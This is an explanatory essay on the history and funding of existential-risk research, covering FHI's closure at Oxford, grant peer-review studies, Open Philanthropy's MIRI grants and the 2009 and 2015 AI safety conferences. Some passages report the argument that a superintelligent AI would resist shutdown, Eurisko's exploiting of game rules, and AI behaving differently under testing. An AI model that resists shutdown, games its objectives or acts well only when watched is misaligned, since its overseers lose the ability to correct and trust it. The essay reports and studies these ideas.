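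Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thinks the faculty and the institute valued different things. The faculty wanted papers in prestigious journals that other scholars would cite, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world. The difference grew as FHI attracted money with fewer conditions. In its early years, when it had little money, FHI had to write conventional papers to satisfy funders, and philosophers valued those papers too. Generous donors later freed FHI from having to write them, which gave the faculty one less reason to put up with the institute.

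This disagreement existed by 2017, three years before the freeze. It may better explain why few philosophers defended FHI than why the faculty acted in 2020. A former staff member wondered whether jealousy also played a part, but offered nothing to confirm it.

Neither FTX's collapse nor the email can have caused the freeze by damaging FHI's reputation, because the freeze began about two years before the collapse and more than two years before the email became public. FHI had also lost many of its staff by June 2022, before either event. The email might still have influenced the decision not to renew contracts, which came only months after the investigation ended. Bostrom says the university denied any connection when he asked, and it has not contradicted him. Even if the denial is true, the affair kept FHI's director from negotiating for about seven months, when the institute badly needed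 someone to negotiate.

The explanation that best fits the dates is that FHI grew beyond what the faculty could comfortably administer and had done little to make the faculty want to find more capacity. FHI probably needed so much of the faculty's help because of bureaucracy, and received little of it because of its own conduct.

### What Oxford has said

*Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, in the student newspaper Cherwell, quotes a university spokesperson who called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the research team for an important contribution. *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, in the Oxford Times, reports the university's statement that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so.

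Neither statement explains what was wrong with FHI's structure, why the freeze began or whether Oxford seriously considered the alternatives. Bostrom says the university gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI.

A lack of administrators is a believable reason to slow the growth of an institute with 40 staff, but a weaker reason to close one that had already shrunk so much. Donors were willing to pay for FHI's administration, and Oxford has not explained why more administrators would not have solved the problem. Money alone might not have been enough, since faculty officials would still have had to supervise the new administrators and take responsibility for their decisions.

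Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new lab in the same faculty, the Human-Centered AI Lab, which promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough assumes that it was meant to replace FHI. The university has not confirmed this, and a new lab with a few academics may need far less administration than FHI did. But the faculty was evidently willing to house another group working on the future of AI, though not FHI itself.

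### Two other Oxford groups

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside FHI. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, joined in 2017 to set up a programme on how governments and companies should manage AI, and it became FHI's largest team. GovAI left the university in 2021 and continued successfully as an independent organisation. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions.

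GovAI's success is evidence that researchers could leave Oxford without losing their audience, although GovAI had first spent four years there building a team and a reputation under the university's name. A group that started independently with the same idea in 2017 might have found it harder to recruit people or get officials to listen. GovAI's departure also left FHI smaller and did nothing to solve the problems of the researchers who stayed.

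The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is a closer comparison because it stayed in the Faculty of Philosophy. It opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, and its subjects included existential risk, AI and the long-term future. It moved into the same building as FHI. Ough describes GPI as less zany than FHI, with work that other academics could more easily recognise as scholarship.

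The publications listed in the Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* support his description. They include papers in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, and work by affiliated economists in the *American Economic Review*. Some papers challenge ideas on which much of the field depends. David Thorstad, for example, argued in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. GPI also held 20 academic workshops and trained young economists who went on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. A philosophy faculty can easily see the value of such work, even if its members think the conclusions are wrong.

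GPI also received money through outside charities. Open Philanthropy gave it £2,065,000 for operating costs through Effective Ventures, and later another £2,395,000 through Effective Ventures and the university. So paying for operations through an outside charity can't have been enough by itself to turn the faculty against FHI.

GPI closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI, and has given no public reason. It had lasted seven years, compared with almost 19 for FHI. Before it closed, GPI had seemed for about a year to show that an institute could study these subjects at Oxford if it behaved more like a normal academic department. Ough's book still presents it as the organisation that survived the faculty's bureaucracy.

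Conventional papers may have made it easier for GPI to work within the faculty, but they did not prevent its closure. The closure does not show that the faculty disliked the whole subject, since institutes also close because their funding ends or their leaders want to do something else. Without a stated reason for the closure, GPI is better evidence about how an institute can work within a faculty than about how long it can expect to stay there.

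### What the Oxford name was worth

FHI owed its existence to Oxford, which later closed it. Bostrom held a post in the Faculty of Philosophy when he heard that James Martin planned to pay for research on the future, and the post allowed him to make his case to Oxford's development office. An unknown philosopher without a university post would have had much more trouble getting access to Martin's gift, the largest in Oxford's history.

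Oxford's name also attracted recruits. One graduate of Yale Law School volunteered to do office chores and later took a low-paid administrative job. From 2018 FHI offered scholarships to doctoral students already at Oxford. It attracted people from law, engineering, medicine and zoology, whom an independent charity would have had to find one by one.

The university's protection against ridicule may have mattered even more. Ough gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked outside academia until he and Bostrom wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI for a Cambridge University Press handbook. The chapter brought Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas into academic literature. Bostrom joked in a 2018 poem about FHI that the institute's superhero costumes blended in with the scholarly gowns.

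An independent institute has to run its own payroll, sponsor its own visas and defend itself if someone sues, which is easy to overlook from inside a slow bureaucracy. It still has to answer emails about its grants, though perhaps fewer of them. But it can set its own salaries, employ software engineers and accept money in an emergency.

Being part of Oxford probably became less worthwhile for FHI over time. In 2005 hardly anyone worked on existential risk, and Oxford's name made a strange subject respectable enough to start work on. By 2020 the field had large donors, a supply of young researchers and several other organisations, so the name mattered less. Membership had also become more burdensome, because an institute of 40 needs many more approvals than an institute of four.

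Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. FHI could then have left Oxford with nearly all its staff and much of its largest award unspent, though Open Philanthropy would have had to agree to move the money. By 2023, FHI's largest team had gone and many of its junior researchers had found other jobs.

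## How reviewers judge research that belongs to no discipline

Oxford's officials decided only whether FHI could accept a grant. At a research council, scientists from other universities judge whether the research deserves one. Their approval helps an existential-risk institute beyond the money, because academics tend to treat a competitive grant as a sign that a subject is respectable.

Applicants to research councils usually begin by naming their field. The Australian Research Council lists 1,238 fields, and applicants choose one or more and give each a percentage. The council then assigns the proposal to a panel and looks for reviewers who know the topic. Staff may approach people the applicants cite, or match keywords against a database of researchers' interests, as *Why can't we make research grant allocation systems more consistent?* explains. In a very diverse field, some proposals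 still go to reviewers who know little about the topic.

The reviewers score each proposal, often on several criteria. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers four Norwegian funders, three of which ask reviewers to score excellence, impact and implementation from one to seven. The council combines the scores, sometimes after the panel has discussed them, and ranks the proposals. It funds them from the top down until the money runs out. The funding line is the score of the last proposal it can afford.

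*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, funds fewer than one application in six. It also cites earlier research in which scientists gave up between a third and a half of the projects that funders had turned down.

### One bad score

Suppose a council asks three reviewers to score each proposal out of ten, averages their scores and can afford to fund every proposal that averages 7.3 or more.

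| Proposal | Scores | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of extinction risk | 9, 9, 3 | 7.0 | Rejected |
| Conventional study | 7.5, 7.5, 7.5 | 7.5 | Funded |
| Study of extinction risk, with a slightly kinder third reviewer | 9, 9, 4 | 7.33 | Funded |

Two of the three reviewers think the extinction study is much better than the conventional one, but it loses because of the third reviewer's score. One more point from that reviewer would have prevented the loss.

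The result also depends on who happens to review the proposal. If three-quarters of all qualified scientists would give the extinction study a 9 and the rest would give it a 3, its average score across all of them would be 7.5, the same as the conventional study's. With three reviewers chosen at random, the conventional study would always get the money, but the extinction study would get it only if all three gave it a 9, which would happen 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 42% of the time.

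Disagreement can also help a proposal. If the council has less money and the line rises to 8, the conventional study never succeeds, while the extinction study still succeeds 42% of the time. A divisive proposal does badly when the line is a little below its true average and comparatively well when the line is above it. A low average reliably reduces a proposal's chances, and several features of existential-risk research could lower its average.

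### Why existential-risk proposals are awkward to review

Even choosing a review panel is difficult. If a proposal asks whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, computer scientists may think it is philosophy, and philosophers may think it depends on engineering they cannot assess. Specialists in risk analysis may ask where the data are. Each panel can reasonably conclude that another one should fund it. Bammer adds in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?* that researchers from a single discipline may be poorly equipped to judge how a project plans to combine several.

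Estimates of extinction risk also lack direct evidence. An engineer can estimate the risk of a flood from past floods, but humanity has never gone extinct. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if half of all civilisations had destroyed themselves by now, the survivors would still look back on a history without extinctions. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reports his version of this argument, which is that nobody can endure extinction twice, so we cannot use history to estimate how likely it is. Bostrom concludes that the most worrying dangers are those Earth has never encountered. A reviewer could accept this reasoning and still wonder how the applicants would find out if they were wrong.

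Reviewers also look at the applicants' earlier work. A panel that looks for articles in its own field's journals, earlier grants and permanent posts will find fewer of them at FHI or MIRI than in an ordinary department, even if the researchers are very able.

Finally, Bostrom told Khatchadourian, "Traditionally, this topic domain has been occupied by cranks." He gave the example of a retired physicist who can no longer do serious work and writes a popular book instead. He believed that the fear of looking like a crackpot keeps good researchers away. If he was right, more of the remaining work is poor, and reviewers who see it have some grounds for their low opinion of the subject.

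### What happens to novel and interdisciplinary proposals

Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment on how experts treat novelty at an American medical school that was offering seed grants for research on diseases of the endocrine system, the glands that produce hormones. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals. The researchers recruited 142 evaluators from the school and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals to score from one to ten, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

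To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. Other things equal, the most novel proposal scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. This estimate uses the 689 scores for which the researchers knew enough about the applicants to adjust for their publications and citations.

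Reviewers mainly penalized the most novel fifth of the proposals. Among less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. The researchers think reviewers misread ideas outside the framework they know, but concede that highly novel proposals may be worse on average.

In the same experiment, evaluators scored proposals lower when the topic was close to their own expertise. The nearest evaluators scored about one point below the most distant, probably because specialists noticed more faults. This finding gives less support to existential-risk institutes that blame ignorant reviewers. Existential risk has few specialists, so its proposals would usually go to distant reviewers, who on this evidence should be more generous. But even the most distant evaluators in the experiment were medical researchers who agreed that disease was worth studying, whereas a computer scientist who thinks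 that extinction by AI is science fiction may not think the subject is worth studying at all.

In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme between 2010 and 2014. They scored each proposal using a measure that ecologists use to describe how varied the species in an area are. A proposal scored zero if it belonged to a single field and came closer to one the more evenly it combined fields that were far apart. A project by biologists and artists therefore scored higher than one by biochemists and geneticists.

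The chance of success fell steadily as this score rose. The formula for their fitted line is

success = 1 / (1 + e<sup>1.355 + 0.403d</sup>),

where *d* is the interdisciplinarity score. At *d* = 0 it gives 20.5%, at *d* = 0.5 it gives 17.4%, and at *d* = 1 it gives 14.7%. An extremely interdisciplinary proposal thus had a bit more than two-thirds of the chance of one that stayed within a single field. The pattern held after the researchers took account of the applicants' main field, their number and the type of university.

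That puts mixed projects at a real disadvantage but doesn't exclude them, and it doesn't prove that the reviewers were biased. Bromham and colleagues suggest that reviewers may not understand all parts of a mixed project, but also that such projects may be less focused or of lower average quality. They had no independent measure of quality to show which explanation was right.

### How much reviewers disagree

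If reviewers often disagree about ordinary science, a divided panel is weak evidence that something is wrong with existential-risk research. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, copied the NIH's procedure and had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications. They found no agreement on quality, in either the scores or the written comments. Reviewers also differed in how they converted strengths and weaknesses into numbers, so "several minor weaknesses" could lower one reviewer's score more than another's. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

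This finding needs a large qualification, because the applications were real ones that the NIH had already funded, some immediately and the others after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Reviewers had no bad proposals to agree on and had to tell good ones from excellent ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found the same pattern in ordinary competitions, where pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33 to 35% of the best ones. Peer review is therefore better at removing poor proposals than at choosing among strong ones.

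Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel into closer agreement, but it did not make different panels agree. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between them, slightly worse than chance. The opinion a proposal received therefore depended on which panel discussed it, so for an unusual proposal it is especially important whether anyone on the panel is willing to defend it.

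The largest recent study covers both successful and unsuccessful applications. Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews, written between 2013 and 2024, from the four Norwegian funders and could use about 89,000 in their main analysis. For a single review, differences between the applications accounted for only 18 to 29% of the variation in scores, depending on the funder. The rest came from the reviewers and the circumstances of the review.

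Averaging several reviews helps. If a single review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With three reviewers, the Norwegian figures give a reliability of 0.40 to 0.55. Researchers often treat 0.75 as good, but reaching it would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application. The funders used three to five on average.

Hesselberg and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that hand-picked experts disagreed with each other more than general panel members did. The difference was about 15% of the average disagreement. Reviewers also disagreed most in the humanities and least in mathematics and the natural sciences, although an earlier Austrian study found reviews more reliable in the humanities than in the biosciences. If this Norwegian pattern holds elsewhere, an institute in a philosophy faculty faces more uncertain reviews than a group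 of physicists.

Reviewers' stable habits, such as harshness, accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing a council's strictest reviewers would do little to reduce it. A council also may not want everyone to agree. The researchers point out that reviewers with different knowledge may notice different faults, and that perfect agreement could mean the reviewers are too alike.

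Low agreement among reviewers is common, but some schemes seem to avoid it. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* describes very high agreement in a large European programme that usually gave each proposal to three experts.

None of these studies examined existential-risk research. The general findings on disagreement probably apply to it, because disagreement appears in many fields and comes from the way people turn judgements into numbers. The penalty for crossing disciplines may apply too, since the Australian programme covered everything from engineering to philosophy. The novelty result is less certain to apply. A claim that humanity might soon go extinct is very different from an unusual pair of medical keywords, and reviewers could treat it much more harshly or welcome the change. Nobody seems to have counted how often research councils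 reject existential-risk proposals, or compared them with proposals of similar quality on other subjects.

### Good reasons to say no

A reviewer can reasonably reject a proposal to estimate the risk of human extinction because even a century of waiting would barely test the estimate. Suppose one researcher puts the risk this century at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the estimates. If it survives, the first researcher will have given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so an observer who began with no preference between them should favour the second by only 52% to 48%.

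The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, put the objection more briefly to Khatchadourian: "I am a scientist. Show me the evidence." He didn't rule out Bostrom's concerns, but decades earlier he had considered some of the same questions and decided the problem was too remote to think about productively. A council that can fund only one proposal in six can believe a question is important and still prefer to fund work on one that somebody can answer.

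Evidence about AI safety is hard to produce even for systems that already exist. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, explains that most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, while safety researchers have to show that it will never do something terrible. A system that behaves well in 99.9% of tests would be a success in most of computer science, but its safety depends on what happens in the other 0.1% and on whether the tests included the dangerous situations at all. An advanced system might also behave well because it is being tested.

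Navaie supports safety research but thinks its standards of evidence are too low. In a pilot study he read ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour acceptable to people. He found no independent replication, outside audit or external test of the central claim in any of them, though nine included a serious discussion of their limitations. He coded the papers alone, and he calculated that with a sample of ten, the true share of papers with independent checks could still be as high as 28%.

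Such objections apply to some existential-risk research much more than to the rest. A historian can study how close past nuclear crises came to war, a biologist can measure how quickly a laboratory detects a leak, and a philosopher can ask how anyone should choose when the probabilities are unknown. None of them needs a reliable estimate of the probability of human extinction. A reviewer would be wrong to reject all three because the subject sounds like science fiction, but may be right to reject a proposal that rests on a probability nobody can check.

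### Two proposals that succeeded

The European Research Council awarded Bostrom an Advanced Grant, which it reserves for established researchers, for a philosophical project titled *Uncertainty and Precaution: Ethical Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats*. Reviewers judge both the project and the applicant's record. By 2015 Bostrom had many academic publications and a widely discussed book, *Superintelligence*, so he didn't have the problem that younger researchers at FHI had.

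The project's subject, decisions under uncertainty, also belonged to established disciplines. Philosophers and economists have long studied it, so a reviewer from either field could say whether the project would add to what they knew. Nobody on the panel had to believe that extinction was likely. The council keeps its reviewers' reports confidential, so this explanation is an inference from the project and the rules of the scheme. A couple of years earlier, the council had narrowly rejected a large bid from Cambridge's CSER, so it was evidently prepared to consider such work, but an institute couldn't count on getting a grant.

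In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds academic research, awarded a ten-year grant of £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The University of Oxford's *Spreading the word about 'existential threat'* describes the centre as a collaboration between Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, with its offices in Cambridge. FHI was one of the partners. The centre would explore "the opportunities and challenges to humanity from the development of artificial intelligence".

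That description made the centre easier to support than an institute for studying extinction. People who worried about unemployment, privacy or the legal status of robots could see a use for it, as could people who expected great benefits from AI. The trust also ran a separate competition for large new centres, so proposals didn't have to fit a panel's existing priorities. The four universities had conventional track records. By then AI had become a prominent subject, and many of its leading researchers had just begun to discuss safety in public.

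The trust has not published a full account of its reasons, so it is impossible to tell how much each of these advantages mattered. The broad subject had a drawback for people who cared mainly about extinction. When Khatchadourian asked Bostrom about the growing interest in immediate problems such as privacy and driverless cars, Bostrom said he feared that it would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term". He also thought it might be useful to build bridges to the people working on those problems.

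### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to judge MIRI, an institute whose work was much further from ordinary academic research. MIRI's researchers were trying to describe mathematically how an ideal reasoner should behave, including one that reasons about itself or about facts it hasn't had time to work out. They argued that people ought to understand such reasoning in principle before anyone builds a machine more capable than humans. The work fell between logic, decision theory and computer science, and few people outside MIRI's circle had an opinion of its quality.

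Open Philanthropy therefore organised its own peer review. It asked outside academics and its own technical advisers to study several of MIRI's recent papers. They considered how impressive the results were and whether the research would make AI safer if it succeeded. This was a fairer test than most research councils would have given MIRI, because Open Philanthropy already accepted that risks from advanced AI were important and so would not count the subject itself against the proposal.

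The reviews were mostly discouraging. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its approach looked less promising than other AI safety research the foundation could support. It compared all the work under review to what a bright graduate student might achieve in one to three years without supervision. MIRI's staff told the foundation that they disagreed, but MIRI welcomed the grant that followed.

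Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for general support, less than it would have considered if the reviews had been better. The foundation said it had strong reservations about the research. But it thought that MIRI had done a lot to draw attention to the risks of AI when hardly anyone else was interested, and that unusual work might turn out to be valuable even if most experts couldn't see why. A small grant supported the work without suggesting that the foundation was convinced of its value.

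Days after the announcement, in September 2016, MIRI published a long paper on what it called logical induction. The paper gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that are true or false but that nobody has yet proved, and for improving those probabilities over time. The authors define improvement by imagining traders who bet on the statements at prices set by the method. The method succeeds if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The method is far too slow to use, but the paper proves that it exists.

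A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation reviewed this paper for Open Philanthropy and was very positive. In 2017 the foundation gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier amount. The foundation remained sceptical overall, but said the case that MIRI's work might prove extremely valuable was now much stronger. It had also made several other grants for AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach over all others.

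A research council that averaged the reviews would probably have rejected MIRI both times. If one reviewer gives a proposal 9 and two give it 4, the average is 5.7, far below the funding line in the earlier example. Open Philanthropy could give most of the weight to the enthusiastic review. This lets a philanthropic funder support ideas that only a few good judges believe in, but it also makes it easier to justify a grant the funder already wants to make. The enthusiastic reviewer was already interested in AI safety and may have been readier than most to see the paper's value.

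At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that the main research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed. This is weak evidence that the grant was unwise, because a funder that deliberately backs long shots should expect most of them to fail. Open Philanthropy's decision to publish the criticism along with the grant is easier to defend, because it let other donors read why the experts were unimpressed and decide for themselves. A research council normally shows reviews only to the applicant.

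### Asteroids and extraterrestrials

Two groups of astronomers had met similar ridicule earlier. In the 1980s, scientists who wanted to search for asteroids on course to hit Earth complained that their requests for money met a "giggle factor". Those who listened for radio signals from other civilisations heard jokes about little green men. NASA eventually got a permanent asteroid programme, but the US Congress stopped NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence after a year.

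The asteroid researchers could point to past impacts. In 1980 a team led by the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. They had found that rock from that time contained unusually high levels of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. Scientists identified the probable crater in Mexico about a decade later. In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks the size of the Earth.

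Asteroid researchers could also set a target and measure their progress towards it. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and it reached that goal a little over a decade later. Congress had meanwhile asked it to look for smaller ones. Khatchadourian reports that by 2015 NASA was spending $40 million a year on the search and had found nothing significant heading for Earth. This result was useful to taxpayers because every asteroid that astronomers track and rule out makes the remaining risk smaller.

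Researchers searching for extraterrestrial intelligence had no past case to show, and they could learn little from hearing nothing. Another civilisation might be broadcasting from a star they hadn't examined or at a different frequency, or it might not exist. Senator William Proxmire, who gave mocking awards for wasteful public spending, gave the search one in 1978 and later persuaded Congress to cut off its money. The astronomer Carl Sagan talked him out of his opposition, and the funding returned. NASA began a much larger survey in October 1992, but Congress cancelled it a year later at the urging of Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada.

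The survey cost about $12 million a year, less than a tenth of 1% of NASA's budget. Committees of leading astronomers had recommended the search more than once, and it used the ordinary methods of radio astronomy, so its cancellation was not a failure of peer review. The scientists had won the legitimacy that FHI and MIRI were still looking for, but it didn't protect them from politicians who thought the subject was silly. The programme was also so small that few voters or companies would miss it.

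Only some research on existential risk has past cases to work from. People who study pandemics or nuclear war have them, as the asteroid researchers did. Those who studied superintelligent machines in 2015 had no examples of what they feared, and could not say when they would have searched enough. Their work should still have been easier to defend to politicians than the radio astronomers' was, because if the machines turned out to be dangerous, people would want the work to have been done beforehand.

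In 1993, radio astronomers lost their public programme to search for extraterrestrial intelligence, although most of their colleagues supported it. The SETI Institute, a non-profit in California, raised money from technology entrepreneurs, including the founders of Hewlett-Packard, and resumed part of the search in 1995. The institute now depended on a few rich people who liked the idea.

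## How AI scientists came to take the subject seriously

Most of the scientists who built AI systems thought the danger from superintelligent machines was remote or imaginary, so people who worried about it lacked the support that radio astronomers had from their own discipline. Hardly anyone can judge unaided whether a machine might one day escape human control, so funders, journal editors and students rely on the judgment of the people who make the machines. If a famous professor ridicules a subject, a student will probably write a thesis on something else.

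The same deference can also help a subject. After AI researchers published an open letter on safety in January 2015, an official at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large American science funder, contacted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook. Open Philanthropy understood that the letter was part of the reason. Russell argued that one of the NSF's calls for proposals should include language like that of a new AI safety grant programme. A philosopher at FHI would have had much more trouble getting a hearing at the NSF.

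### Asilomar, 2009

In 2007 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional body for AI researchers, elected Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as its president. Khatchadourian reports that the association had previously paid almost no attention to the social effects of its members' work. Horvitz had been friendly with I. J. Good, the statistician who first described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines until they far surpass people. He remembered Good as having many half-baked ideas, and it amused him that outsiders now studied this one like scripture. But he thought AI researchers should check whether they needed to do anything about it.

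Horvitz and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, chaired a panel to find out. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. Nearly all were AI researchers, among them Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Oren Etzioni. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky was on the list. After several months of emails and phone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975.

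The panel's chairs summarised its findings in an interim report, Horvitz and Selman (2009), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion or any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One of its groups suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The panel also wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

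David McAllester, who led the group on long-term outcomes, was less comfortable than most. He told Khatchadourian that claiming to be 99% certain of safety for fifty years "feels like hubris to me". Selman remembered the general mood as academic interest in something that was not going to happen.

The 2009 panel of AI researchers saw less urgency than biologists had in 1975, mainly because of the state of the technology. In 1975 biologists had just learned to alter genes and had suspended some of their experiments, while AI researchers in 2009 openly called progress in their field disappointing. That was a fair reason for not hurrying, but a weak one for reassuring the public. If the panel needed further work even to define an intelligence explosion, it could not reliably say how likely one was.

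### A best-seller and its critics

Bostrom made the most ambitious attempt to persuade people by argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He reasons that a machine could come to surpass people in nearly every field, perhaps suddenly, and that its goals need not resemble human ones. With almost any goal, it would have a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off, since it could achieve little once it was off. He concludes that people would have to work out how to control such a machine before it existed.

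One of his examples is Eurisko, a program from 1981 that taught itself a naval war game. It won a national tournament with a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships, most of which were meant to be destroyed. The organisers changed the rules, and the next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. This is good evidence that a program can pursue the goal it was given by means that nobody would have chosen, but much weaker evidence that a program would resist being switched off, since Eurisko was never in a position to do so.

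The book became a best-seller, and Bill Gates recommended it. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. AI researchers were much less enthusiastic. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, said it was ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Etzioni spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", though he granted that the field would one day have to face the philosophical questions. Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, thought the argument was really about religion.

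Feigenbaum and Etzioni objected mainly to the timing. Neither had shown that people could control a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Russell, the book's most prominent supporter in AI, made this complaint about the whole debate and told the story of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the papers the next day, went for a walk in irritation and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

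The story is a good warning against confident denials, but AI researchers have also made bold predictions that failed. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, announced in the 1950s that machines would match human intelligence in the visible future. Decades of disappointment followed, and people who had lived through them had some reason to ignore the next such announcement.

### Puerto Rico, 2015

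In January 2015 FLI brought both camps together for three days in Puerto Rico. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 79 participants and credits Jaan Tallinn with paying for the whole conference. The participants included AI researchers, legal scholars and people who already worked on AI safety. Max Tegmark, the physicist who ran FLI, told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but that people were ready to listen to each other by the time Bostrom's session began.

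Participants agreed on an open letter that called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". By the end of the year, more than 8,600 people had signed it, including the founders of DeepMind and the heads of AI research at several large companies. The letter came with a list of research questions that computer scientists could start working on with existing methods, such as how to prove that a program meets its specification or how to protect it from manipulation.

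People could sign the letter without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI research, signed it and later became the best-known critic of that view. The mild wording probably helped FLI get so many signatures, but it also makes the signatures poor evidence of agreement with Bostrom.

Still, many AI researchers had changed their views considerably since Asilomar. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman attributed the change to progress that seemed to be accelerating and, above all, to machine perception, which had begun to work after more than fifty years of trying. Researchers had built planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world. Once machines could recognise what was in front of them, all of those methods became more useful at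 the same time.

The cause was deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on huge amounts of data. Selman pointed out that the main ideas dated from the 1980s and that many researchers had given up on them. The ideas turned out to need several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Experts had therefore failed to foresee a breakthrough in their own field even though they already had the main ideas behind it, which made Feigenbaum's talk of "eons" sound less authoritative.

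Tomaso Poggio of MIT had a similar experience in public. In October 2014 he said it would take at least twenty years of basic research before a machine could describe the content of a picture. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told Khatchadourian that the system only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw, though he added that human intelligence might be the same thing.

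### Musk's $10 million

Musk announced a $10 million gift for AI safety research just after the conference. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he decided to give after seeing how many leading AI researchers had signed the letter. He had praised Bostrom's book the year before, so he presumably already believed AI was dangerous, but the signatures meant that serious researchers would probably apply for his money.

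The Future of Life Institute (FLI, 2015) reported about 300 grant applications in March 2015. Applicants requested a total of $105 million, according to FLI's annual report. After a first review, FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. In July it announced 37 winners, about 12% of the applicants.

| Type of award | Number | Total | Largest award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4,756,023 | $342,727, to Russell |
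| Research centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000, to Bostrom |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | $180,000, to Wendell Wallach of Yale |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 | |

These totals are sums of the individual awards in the annual report, which states a total of $7.1 million. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total at $6.5 million. The difference is a little odd for a programme of only 37 grants, but it doesn't affect any argument here.

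Musk contributed up to $6 million to the round, at $2 million a year for three years. This made one-year and two-year projects awkward to fund, since they would leave some of the later years' money unspent. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which helped with this problem and let FLI support more proposals. Open Philanthropy later estimated that about eight of the 37 winners had been below the funding line before it contributed.

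FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the call for proposals, was more alarming than the letter. It warned that creating AI at or above the human level might be the last event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. FLI gave priority to work that would still be relevant if AI greatly surpassed its existing abilities, and sought research that would generally be too speculative or too long-term for ordinary science funders.

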